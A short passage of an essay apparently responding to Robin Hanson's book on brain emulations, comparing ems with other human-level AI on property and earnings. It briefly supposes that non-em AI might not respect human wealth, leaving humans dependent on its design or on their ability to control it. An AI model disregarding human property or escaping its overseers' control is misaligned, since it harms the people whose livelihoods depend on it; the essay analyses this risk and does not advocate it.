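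The row about property shows the loss that matters most to humans. Hanson hopes ems would respect human wealth partly because they would have their own property to protect and would remember life as humans. Other AI software wouldn't have those memories and might not own anything. Humans would then have to rely on how its makers had designed it or on their own ability to control it, and Hanson's comparison of humans to retirees offers little help with either.

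Ems could still arrive after other human-level AI, but they would earn much less. If other software drafts a year's worth of contracts for $50, an em whose hardware costs $100 for that year can't make a living drafting contracts. People might still pay to run ems for research, to let a particular person continue, or for jobs where customers insisted on a human mind. Those ems could fall in love and form clans much as Hanson describes, but they would live on savings or other people's money, like the biological humans in his book.
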